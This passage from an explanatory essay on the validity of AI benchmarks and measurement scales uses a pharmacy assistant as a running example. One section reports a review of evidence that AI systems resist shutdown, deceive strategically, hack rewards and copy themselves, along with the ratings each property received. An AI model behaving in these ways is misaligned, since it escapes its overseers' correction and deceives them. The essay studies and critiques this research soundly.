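Two smaller checks remain. To check criterion validity, the auditor could call customers who agreed to a follow-up and ask what they took. To check construct validity, the pharmacists could judge friendly and blunt versions of the same advice, since their verdict should depend on the dose rather than the tone.

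Asking the consequential question shows a weakness in leaving refusals out of the unsafe rate. The chain could lower that rate by making the assistant refuse every difficult question, so the auditor should report both rates together, the unsafe rate and the refusal rate.

### How published benchmarks fare

Few benchmarks come with this much evidence. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. The experts found at least one weakness in almost every article.

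Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some of them did. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

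The percentages are somewhat uncertain because most of the articles were each read closely by only one expert. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without publishing them at a conference, which may be better or worse than those it covered.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each supposedly measures, then compared how they ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models similarly, and they should agree with each other more than either agrees with a reasoning benchmark.

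For safety concepts, benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, benchmarks in different groups often agreed as strongly as those in the same group. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, were closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that companies often report this score as their only bias result for a new model, so a better score may just show that the model reasons better.

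Two safety benchmarks may disagree because they use different but reasonable definitions. Strong agreement between capability benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean they measure the same ability. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer and larger models may likewise improve at knowledge and reasoning together, which would make separate abilities look like one.

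*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks with predefined triggers. Most (68%) used single exchanges, so they would not test whether a model accounts for a pregnancy that a customer mentioned ten messages earlier. And 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which count a mild insult the same as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

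Yu and colleagues also describe how a chain of proxies weakens validity. Benchmark designers turn "safety" into a set of prompts, then turn the replies into a number such as a refusal rate. Harm may not change in proportion to that number. They suggest multiplying the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests by how often people make such requests, much as the pharmacy's auditor weights routine and complex questions. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. After weighting, estimated exposure to hateful content is about six times that for self-harm content, because the model refuses requests for hateful content less often and people make them more often.

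The idea is sound, but two of the four results in that example are wrong. Yu and colleagues report that the exposure for violence and extremism is 1.15% of queries, but their own formula and inputs give about 0.15%. They report 0.12% for sexual content, which should be about 0.9%. These errors reverse the order of the two categories, so anyone using the table to set priorities would start with the wrong one.

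### Evidence about loss of control

Validity is especially hard to establish for loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways that its developers can no longer reliably predict or steer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess this risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) used the framework from *Measurement to Meaning* to judge 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control.

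Three authors independently rated each study's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided each final rating. If any final rating was "insufficient", they classed the study's evidence as "speculative". Otherwise, if most ratings were "proceed with caution", the study made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it found. If most were "reasonable", it made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Studies that covered several properties received separate ratings for each, which brought the total to 25 assessments. The three raters then combined these into a verdict on each property and considered how stricter or more lenient raters might have changed it.

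| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but fails later) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
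| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its situation) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
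| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean the risk is unlikely. No study got a "reasonable" rating for external validity, and only one did for content validity. In one study of self-preservation, for example, the model could achieve its goal only by taking a harmful action. A model that took this action may have acted to avoid being shut down, or it may just have been solving the problem it was given.

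Uuk and colleagues left out two of the five forms of validity. They omitted criterion validity because nobody has a gold-standard measure of something like strategic deception to compare a test with. This is a good reason, but it means even a study with three "reasonable" ratings might not predict what a model does in use. They omitted consequential validity because they were judging claims about AI, not the social effects of using the tests. That choice is harder to defend in a paper written partly for regulators, who would act on the verdicts. A regulator who misreads "weakly plausible" as "improbable" may do too little, which the paper warns against.

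The paper is from October 2026, but its verdicts are based on studies of models released up to mid-2025. The verdict on situational awareness in particular shouldn't reassure anyone about current models, because it depends heavily on a study in which models failed the tasks, and a failure is weaker evidence about capability than a success. High external validity may also be impossible for the most dangerous properties, since nobody can responsibly let a model escape to see whether it can.

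### Do errors compound?

Many tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, use other software at each stage. One model may write the tasks, another may play the customer, and a program or a third model may grade the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that weaknesses at these stages multiply:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the tasks represent what the test should cover, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ is how well the grading agrees with an independent standard. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75), even though no single stage looks very poor.

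Each stage can fail. On τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. In a separate study using its retail tasks, results on one measure differed between simulated users and real people by 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. In another test, a grader that looked for matching text agreed with human judges barely more than chance would predict.

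The formula is much less secure. Caban calls it a conceptual model rather than a theorem, and it assumes that failures at different stages are unrelated. Take 100 test conversations, of which 30 have a bad task, 20 a badly simulated customer and 25 a wrong grade. If the faults are unrelated, about 42 conversations have none. But if a confusing task also confuses the simulated customer and the grader, the same conversations may fail at every stage, leaving as many as 70 sound. If the faults never overlap, only 25 are sound. So if validity means the share of sound conversations, it can exceed the formula's bound of 42%. Caban says that shared biases make the bound too optimistic, but overlapping faults can also make it too pessimistic.

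The three quantities also have different units, so their product isn't a percentage of anything. V₁ is based on the difference between two sets of tasks, V₂ on the agreement between two sets of outcomes, and V₃ on the agreement between graders, corrected for chance. For τ-bench, Caban takes V₁ from the airline tasks and V₂ from the retail tasks, so the product wouldn't describe either set.

V₃ is often impossible to calculate. Three of the four benchmarks that Caban examines use a fixed rule for grading, so there is no second grader to compare it with. Caban therefore doesn't calculate a total for any of the four. A fixed rule can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong. For example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

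Errors can also cancel out. In the retail study, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The average score could be about right even though the scores on both kinds of task are wrong, and it would become less accurate if the mix of tasks changed.

Caban's advice to check each stage is still good. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. This matters because two graders who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time. The evidence is weaker for the survey's claim that 80% of the papers handled such measures badly, because Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate failures, and the four raters (Caban and three AI models) put the share anywhere from 61% to 84%.

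If the pharmacy's auditor used AI-written questions, simulated customers and an AI grader to save money, they should check a sample from each stage against real questions, real customers and the pharmacists' own grades. They should also check whether the same conversations fail at several stages, and they shouldn't multiply the three results into one score.

### Leaked questions and blind test data

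A model can do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Bean and colleagues expect this to happen even when developers act in good faith, since popular benchmarks end up all over the internet. They give the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests they had memorised some of the old ones. A benchmark can also become less informative over time, even if models never train on its questions, because developers keep the techniques that raise its score.

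Bean and colleagues recommend checking for leaks when creating a benchmark and holding some questions back for later. Creators can also include a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Another option is to generate new questions by a set procedure, but the auditor then has to check that they are as hard as the old ones.

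NIST (2026) is trying to solve the problem with blind test data. It launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme in July with three tests and results from a single model. Researchers and other experts contribute unpublished datasets, each with a task for models to perform, and developers can volunteer their models. NIST keeps the data isolated, runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. It hopes to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas.

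The first tests in NIST's AI evaluation program are for models that handle both images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warned that results from so few tests may not predict performance across real-world applications. It also said that publishing a score doesn't mean government approval.

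Blind data makes a high score better evidence that the model can handle questions it hasn't seen, but it doesn't ensure that the questions measure the right concept. Secrecy can even make bad questions harder to catch, because outsiders can't inspect them, so NIST or an independent expert has to check the content instead.

The pharmacy's auditor should also withhold the test questions from the chain until testing starts. Afterwards the questions will be in the chain's logs, and possibly the developer's, so the next audit will need new ones. Otherwise the chain could fix those 1,000 answers and leave the rest of the assistant unchanged.

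### Exams written for people

Developers often report how their models do on exams written for people, such as university entrance or medical licensing exams. Readers can easily take a score in the top 10% to mean that the model is as capable as a person with that score.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, call this an error about what kind of thing is taking the test. They compare it to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot is dead. Test makers choose a human test's questions and interpret its scores using answers from a particular group of people, which doesn't include language models. The concept itself may not apply to language models either, because psychologists developed ideas such as personality to explain differences between people.

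Comparing people and models fairly requires measurement invariance: test-takers with the same level of the underlying trait should have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If a person and a model know the same amount about medicines, but only the model does worse when the multiple-choice options are reordered, the exam isn't measuring the same thing in both.

A model can appear to have an ordinary human personality just by giving the same answer to every item on a personality test. These tests often ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring for some, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion while agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. If a model answers 4 to everything and half the items are reversed, it averages 3, because each reversed 4 counts as 2. Average human scores are also near the middle,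 between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample, so the model's score would look ordinary.

There is still a good case for using human exams, because experts have already written the questions and agreed on the answers, and the results come with a human comparison. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that comparing models with people can offer valuable insights. *Measurement to Meaning* provides a stronger defence, though it discusses tests in general. If a score reliably predicts something a buyer cares about, the buyer can use it for that purpose without settling which concept it measures. Salaudeen is an author of both papers, and their positions are compatible because a human exam can help predict what a model will do even if it is a poor measure of human-like intelligence.

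The prediction still needs evidence from AI systems, because a link that holds among people may not hold among models. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths competition that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers. Someone who passes a pharmacists' exam has usually also dealt with patients under supervision and learned to ask whether a customer is pregnant, so the exam doesn't have to test everything that this training covers. A model may pass the same exam without having learned to ask that question.

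To find out whether the exam helps it choose a model, the pharmacy chain could run several models in its own software, have pharmacists judge their answers to the same dosing questions, and see whether models with higher exam scores give unsafe advice less often. If they do, the exam is a cheap way to shortlist new models. Until someone has checked this, the developer's score supports only the claim that the model is good at medical exam questions.

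## Deciding which comparisons the scores allow: the proposal for a general measurement theory

The pharmacy's 0.68% counts minor and deadly mistakes alike. Suppose the auditor therefore asks the pharmacists to grade answers from 1 (could kill someone) to 10 (faultless), and the chain wants to use the grades to choose between two versions of its assistant. If the chain averages the grades, either version can have the higher average depending on how the auditor numbers them, even if the pharmacists never make a grading mistake.

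### Four types of scale

Stevens classified scales by how much someone can change the numbers without changing what they mean.

| Scale type | Changes that keep the meaning | Comparisons that make sense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Same or different | Code numbers for developers |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Also higher or lower | The pharmacists' grades |
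| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant (ax + b) | Also the sizes of differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number (ax) | Also how many times larger | Response time |

A rise from 10°C to 20°C equals a rise from 20°C to 30°C, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit (50, 68 and 86 degrees). But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so it makes sense to say that one temperature in kelvins is twice another.

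In Perrier's examples from AI, a model's architecture is nominal, its leaderboard rank is ordinal, and its training time is on a ratio scale. For an interval scale, Perrier offers only a "hypothetical" capability score.

The same number can belong to different types depending on what it stands for. The clinic's patients would get unsafe answers about 3.9 times as often as the shop's customers (2.64% against 0.68%), and that ratio is meaningful because both figures count answers. But the assistant isn't necessarily 3.9 times as dangerous in the clinic, because the mistakes there may be milder or worse. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the same point about exams. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test has 50% more right answers than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better at maths.

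### Averaging the pharmacists' grades

Suppose the pharmacists grade two answers from each version of the assistant. Version A gets 1 and 9, and version B gets 4 and 5. A has the higher mean, 5 to 4.5. However, the pharmacists have only ranked the answers, so any numbers in the same order would record their judgements equally well. The auditor could replace each grade with its square root, which turns 1, 4, 5 and 9 into 1, 2, 2.24 and 3. B then has the higher mean, 2.12 to 2.

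This can't happen on an interval scale. Multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to both means, so the order of the two versions doesn't change.

With ordinal grades, the auditor can still compare how many answers reach each grade. If A had scored 4 and 9, it would have at least as many answers as B at or above every grade, so it would lead however anyone numbered the grades. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, and Perrier suggests it as a way to order systems whose performance varies from run to run. But A scored 1 and 9, so it has both the best answer and the worst, and the auditor can't tell from the grades alone whether the best makes up for the worst. In a pharmacy it presumably doesn't, so the auditor could report how many answers could kill someone.

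Alternatively, the auditor can decide openly how much worse one grade is than another. Yu and colleagues did this in a small benchmark of how models respond to US teenagers with mental health problems. They used experts' judgements to convert the four levels of a clinical scale (0 to 3) into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one model fails six level-1 scenarios and another fails a single level-3 scenario. Adding up the raw levels makes the first model look twice as bad (6 to 3), while adding up the weights makes the second look worse (1 to 0.6). The weights are a value judgement, but so is using the raw levels, which assumes without argument that the worst failures are only three times as bad as the mildest.

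Readers can misunderstand what a ratio compares even when the ratio is legitimate. In scenarios about suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's burden of potential harm is about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, although both models gave substandard responses 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues assume that ChatGPT has 59% of the use and Claude 3%, so most of the gap comes from the difference in how many teenagers use each product.

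Averaging ordinal scores often does no harm. Lewis points out that a statistically significant difference between mean survey answers usually shows which statement people agree with more, even though purists object to averaging answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". An auditor can check whether the choice of numbers matters much by renumbering the grades in several plausible ways and seeing whether the same version leads every time.

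NIST's CoRIx index averages the annotators' and testers' scores, which makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of risk in both. It also takes the highest of the three testing scores as the overall result. This step is safer because, although the three scores must still share a scale, the same one will come out highest however that scale is renumbered, as long as the order is kept.

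### Measuring the speed of progress

People who say that AI progress is speeding up need at least an interval scale, because they are comparing the sizes of improvements. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticises plotting benchmark scores over time and looking for speed-ups in the curve. Lewis explains that this is risky because nearly all of an autopilot's value may lie in the last fraction of a percent before perfect reliability, while even occasional success at scientific breakthroughs could be transformative. The importance of a ten-point gain can therefore vary greatly with the task and the starting score.

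GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's capabilities index, but the index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at about 150 because Epoch changed how it sets the scale. The two-point lead therefore doesn't mean that Astra was 1.2% more capable. Lewis argues that even the gaps between scores depend on an assumption about how ability translates into benchmark results, and that other assumptions fit the data about as well.

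METR's time horizons have the same problem, even though they have a natural unit. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Lewis reports 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, the update (426 minutes) was a larger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). On a logarithmic scale, the update was a more ordinary 1.3 doublings. Lewis suspects that the logarithm is closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, but the measured times alone don't determine which scale is right.

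Chess ratings come closer to an interval scale. A lead of 100 points gives a player about a 64% chance of winning whether the opponent is a beginner or a grandmaster, so equal differences in rating correspond to equal chances of winning. This suits chess because being good at it is nearly the same as winning games. Evaluators could also rate AI models by how often one outscores another on questions. The ratings would then measure a model's odds of outscoring another model, which Lewis doesn't accept as a measure of ability in general.

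### Perrier's programme

Perrier wants a general theory that would require evaluators to settle these questions before they publish a number. One practical reason is that engineers have good methods for estimating risk and reliability, but these work only with inputs of a known scale type. For example, an engineer who multiplies the chance of a failure by its severity needs severity on a ratio scale, and the pharmacists' grades aren't on one. Perrier also hopes that shared scales would let research groups build on each other's results and help regulators set thresholds for licensing.

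The theory would combine the representational theory of measurement, measure theory, and the practical methods of metrology and psychometrics.

**Representation.** The representational theory begins with things and the relations between them, before any numbers. Take a set of AI systems and write A ≽ B for "A is at least as capable as B". A scale is a function φ that gives each system a number and preserves the relation:

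A ≽ B if and only if φ(A) ≥ φ(B)

Both formulas that state this condition in Perrier's paper have the inequality backwards, which would give the more capable system the lower number. One also uses only "if", which is too weak because giving every system a 5 would satisfy it.

Whether such a function exists depends on whether the relation meets certain conditions, called axioms. For a finite set of systems, two axioms are enough for an ordinal scale. Every pair must be comparable (completeness), and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C (transitivity). The evaluator can then score each system by counting the systems in the set that it is at least as capable as, including itself. In a set of three where A beats B and B beats C, A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1.

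An interval or ratio scale needs more structure. Length has a ratio scale because people can lay two rods end to end, and the combined length is the sum of the two lengths. The energy used by two training runs adds up in the same way. Nobody knows what the equivalent way of combining two capabilities would be.

Perrier mentions a possible way around this, additive conjoint measurement, which builds interval scales from trade-offs between attributes. Suppose that raising the pharmacy assistant's reasoning effort from low to medium exactly offsets adding one more medicine to the question, and that raising it from medium to high offsets adding the same medicine. The two increases in effort then have equal effects, although nobody has measured either one directly. If all such trade-offs are consistent, they determine the spacing of the whole scale. Perrier raises this only as a possibility for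 AI and doesn't try it on any data.

**Measure theory** is the mathematics underlying probability. Perrier starts with the set Ω of all states that an AI system could be in, and a collection ℱ of events, the sets of states that evaluators can tell apart by measurement. An "AI observable" is a function φ that assigns a number to each state. It has to be measurable, meaning that for any ordinary range of numbers, the states with values in that range form one of the events in ℱ. Once every event has a probability, so does every range of scores, and evaluators can calculate averages and risks.

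For the pharmacy, a state could include the conversation as well as the software, with φ equal to 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. If the probabilities reflect the mix of questions customers ask, the average of φ is the chance of an unsafe answer, which the auditor estimated at 0.68%.

Metrology supplies calibrated instruments and units for quantities such as power and time, while psychometrics supplies statistical models, such as item response theory, that infer a latent trait from a pattern of answers. Perrier borrows from metrology the distinction between an instrument's indication, such as a raw benchmark score, and a measurement outcome, such as the capability inferred from it. A developer who reports a benchmark score as if it were a capability has skipped the statistical model that should connect the two.

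### Direct measurement, indirect measurement and the stack

Perrier also separates direct from indirect measurement. Evaluators can directly measure voltage or energy consumption with a calibrated instrument, and with access they can read a model's weights exactly. But exact readings may still be hard to interpret, because evaluators can't tell just by reading billions of weights whether the model gives safe advice. Indirect measurement uses one thing as evidence of another, such as task success as a sign of capability, or energy use as a sign of how intensive the training was.

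To show which methods belong where, Perrier divides an AI system into five layers. The pharmacy examples are additions.

| Layer | What evaluators can observe | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Chips, voltage, power | Energy used per answer |
| Systems | Operating systems, delays, failed requests | Seconds before a reply appears |
| Algorithm or model | Weights, decision rules | Which model version is running |
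| Task or behaviour | Answers and actions | Whether an answer gives an unsafe dose |
| Contextual or emergent | Cooperation, alignment with human values | Whether the assistant puts customers' health ahead of sales |

Engineering units work well at the physical layer, while measurement at the contextual layer relies most on inference from behaviour. Separating the layers helps an auditor choose a method and notice when evidence from one layer is used to support a claim about another. For example, the chain might call its assistant "99.9% reliable" because its servers answer 99.9% of requests, but customers would think the figure described the assistant's advice.

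Perrier wants principles for combining measurements from different layers of the stack but doesn't supply them. These principles are what an auditor would most need from a unified theory.

### Four things to declare

The most usable part of the programme is a rule that every measurement claim must come with four declarations. Perrier writes them as a quadruple (ℰ, 𝒩, f, 𝒢). An auditor could fill them in for two of the pharmacy's numbers like this:

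| Declaration | Rate of unsafe answers | Pharmacists' grades |
|---|---|---|
| ℰ: the objects and the relations between them | Sets of answers, compared by how often they are unsafe | Single answers, compared by which is better |
| 𝒩: the number system | Numbers from zero upwards | The whole numbers 1 to 10, in order |
| f: the rule that assigns the numbers | Label the answers, then weight the rates by type of question | Pharmacists follow written guidelines |
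| 𝒢: the changes that keep the meaning | Multiplying by a constant, as in "68 per 10,000" | Renumbering that keeps the order |

The last row would stop the chain from treating the average grade as a fact about safety. The first row could have prevented the confusion on ARC Prize's results page, because if the objects are models running in particular harnesses, the table on that page has to name the harness for each score.

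But Perrier doesn't explicitly ask for the test conditions or the population. An evaluator could fill in all four boxes with "models" as the objects and still leave out the harness. The declarations also need evidence, because the chain could declare that its grades form an interval scale without any evidence that they do.

### Three models and no single scale

Suppose the chain compares models A, B and C on three tasks.

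| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' doses | A | B | C |
| Children's doses | B | C | A |
| Combining medicines | C | A | B |

The chain counts one model as more capable than another if it does better on most of the tasks. A beats B on adults' doses and combinations, B beats C on adults' and children's doses, and C beats A on children's doses and combinations. This relation breaks the axiom of transitivity, so no scale φ can represent it. The scale would need φ(A) > φ(B) > φ(C) > φ(A), which would make φ(A) greater than itself.

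The chain can still produce a ranking by averaging. Each model's average position is 2, so all three tie unless one task gets more weight. Averages can never form a cycle, but they represent a different relation, "has the higher weighted average", and the winner depends on the weights. The chain could instead count one model as at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on every task. That relation is transitive but leaves all three models incomparable.

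Perrier acknowledges that a single linear scale for capability might not exist, in which case the theory would need several dimensions or a partial ordering. This is a large concession, because much of the appeal of a general theory lies in comparing systems as a whole.

The example is artificial. Lewis notes that a real model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, so a single scale can be a decent summary. The scale is least reliable for closely matched models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose order on Epoch's index reverses for software engineering.

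People fit the scale less well than models do. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places human groups and AI models on one axis, but calls this "arguably quite objectionable" because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so it extends the analysis to four skill axes. The *ADELE technical blog* goes further, calling it inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three underlying capabilities while also describing their abilities as jagged. The pharmacy can compare models separately on adults' doses, children's doses and combinations, then weight the results by what its own customers ask, without settling this question.

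### What measurability leaves out

Perrier says that an observable lacks a mathematical foundation if nobody can express it as a measurable function. It is useful to demand this of someone who claims to have measured a model's "understanding", but it is a very weak test of whether a measure is any good. The number of letters in a reply is a measurable function, and so is the number of times the reply contains "ask your pharmacist". If ℱ contains every possible set of states, every function is measurable, so the condition doesn't exclude any of them.

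The condition does rule out some quantities when ℱ contains only the events an auditor can distinguish. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives the same refusal whether the filter blocked a message or the model declined to answer. An auditor who sees only the replies can't tell the two events apart, so the share of dangerous requests that get past the filter isn't measurable from those replies. This restates mathematically why auditors need more than query access. To judge whether a quantity they can measure is the right one, they still need the evidence of validity that Salaudeen and colleagues ask for.

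Perrier's paper is an extended abstract from July 2025. Perrier promises a fuller treatment in later work but doesn't seem to have published it yet. The abstract contains no test that an evaluator could run and doesn't apply the theory to any model. Other researchers have gone further with parts of the task. Truong and Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2026), which includes code and datasets, treats evaluation as inferring latent properties from observed responses. Like Perrier, they complain that leaderboards report scores without specifying their scale. They concentrate on statistical models and don't cover the hardware and software layers.

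### Is there such a thing as capability?

Suppose a model scores 90% on one medical exam and 70% on another. A realist, who believes that "medical capability" is a real property of the model, will ask which exam measures it better. A strict operationalist holds that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. On that view, the two exams measure two different things, and neither can be an inaccurate measure of medical capability.

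Operationalism helps evaluators describe honestly what they did, but it makes bad measures hard to criticise. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) say they think a benchmark average is like a temperature reading taken by people who have no theory of heat. To measure a cup of tea, these imagined people dip in several glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight indicators react, so they report a temperature of 62.5%. The figure would tend to rise with hotter tea, but it would also change if they used a different kind of chocolate, and they couldn't use it to predict anything about boiling water.

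Lewis makes a similar objection from ordinary language. People know that the dollar value of someone's birthday presents is a terrible measure of a happy childhood, even if they don't know exactly what a happy childhood is. They couldn't judge the measure to be bad if it defined the concept.

Perrier adopts "methodological realism", which assumes that AI systems have stable latent attributes and then tests the assumption. Consistent and predictive results from a measurement model count as evidence that the attribute is real, but this evidence may be weak. Truong and Koyejo require that an attribute exists and causes the responses, but they explain that substantively different structures can imply the same data. For example, scores on a set of benchmarks could rise and fall together because one general ability drives them all, or because separate skills reinforce each other. Both explanations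 may predict the next score almost equally well.

Voudouris and colleagues offer a more specific kind of realism. They treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which the glass has even if nobody ever drops it. To measure fragility, someone varies the force and records when the glass breaks. To measure a capability, an evaluator varies what the task demands and records how the chance of success changes:

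p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, π describes the situation and θ stands for the system's hidden properties. For arithmetic, π might include the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying the sum requires. The evaluator has to fix these measures before testing. Otherwise "difficult" would mean "what the system gets wrong", and the explanation would be circular. The result is a curve, or a value read from it, such as the most steps the system can handle reliably.

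The pharmacy's auditor could do this by counting the medicines in each question. If unsafe answers are rare with up to three medicines and common with five, the chain could send longer lists to a pharmacist. A single average wouldn't show that pattern. The auditor also has to say whether the test covers the model or the whole assistant. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is less likely to break in the box, but a hard enough shake can still break it.

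Voudouris and colleagues tie propensities to incentives, such as a user's apparent urgency or signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. Propensities need a different kind of curve because more of one isn't always better or worse. An assistant with too little caution recommends dangerous doses, while one with too much refuses to help a parent with a feverish child. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a model in which a system succeeds on a task when its propensity falls within a certain interval and fails otherwise, provided nothing else affects the result. A leaderboard that ranks assistants from least to most cautious therefore wouldn't show which is best. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that adding propensities to capabilities improves predictions of performance.

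Measuring dispositions could also help with tests that are too dangerous to run. Engineers estimate how much load a material can take without loading it to catastrophic failure, and evaluators might give models harmless tasks that make the same demands as dangerous ones. But Voudouris and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is finding properties that the harmless and dangerous tasks share, and that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a problem hard for a language model. They outline a plan for an arithmetic example but report no results.

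*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) puts a related idea into practice by using general scales to rate what tasks demand. Some problems with scale types remain, since the paper accepts that the choice of scale for a latent factor is arbitrary. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) looks for fixed points in human performance, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. It acknowledges the objection that difficulty may work so differently for people and AI that a common scale is wishful thinking. This objection should be tested first, because a scale with human reference points would be of little use if models found the "easy" tasks hard.

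### Who writes the standard

A common standard also gives power to whoever writes it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that popular benchmarks become standards in practice and then influence what researchers build. It cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, co-written by Kraft, that found several with too many questions about men and Western places. Popular benchmarks came mainly from elite Western institutions. A model that does well on them may seem to know about the world in general when it mostly knows the parts the benchmark writers cared about.

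Their example of RealToxicityPrompts shows how such a standard can persist and shape years of research, even when it was a poor choice. This widely used benchmark relies on an automated service, the Perspective API, to score how toxic a model's text is. Branford and Kraft write that researchers have come to accept its scores as the standard for toxicity despite their known biases, and that the service is due to close.

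The same could happen with medicines. Suppose a national body adopts a severity scale that treats an overdose as grave and inadequate pain relief as trivial. Developers would train assistants to err towards doses that are too low. Patients in chronic pain might reasonably object, but by then regulators and insurers would have built their rules around the scale, and changing it would make old results incomparable with new ones.

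Without common standards, each company still makes value judgements of its own, often without writing them down. An explicit standard at least gives the patients something to dispute. Perrier's declarations help by showing which relation a number represents, but they don't require anyone to say who chose that relation. Yu and colleagues recommend stating whose values inform judgements of harm. Anyone who adopts Perrier's rule should add this as a fifth declaration, with a date for reviewing the choice.

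### A common form or common units

Chouldechova and colleagues also propose a common framework for different evaluation practices, but a more modest one. Their template describes every evaluation as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Two auditors who use it can see exactly where their measurements differ, even if one studied dosing advice and the other studied stereotypes, without converting one result into the other. Perrier wants results on scales with known properties so that people can compare them across systems and research groups. This would be more powerful if it worked, but it requires an orderly relation for the scale to represent, and nobody has shown that one exists for general capability.

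The two proposals complement each other. The template records the population, which Perrier's four declarations omit, so an auditor using it can catch the mistake of applying the shop's 0.68% to the clinic. But it doesn't record which changes to a score preserve its meaning, as Perrier's declarations do, so an auditor could fill it in correctly and still wrongly average ordinal grades.

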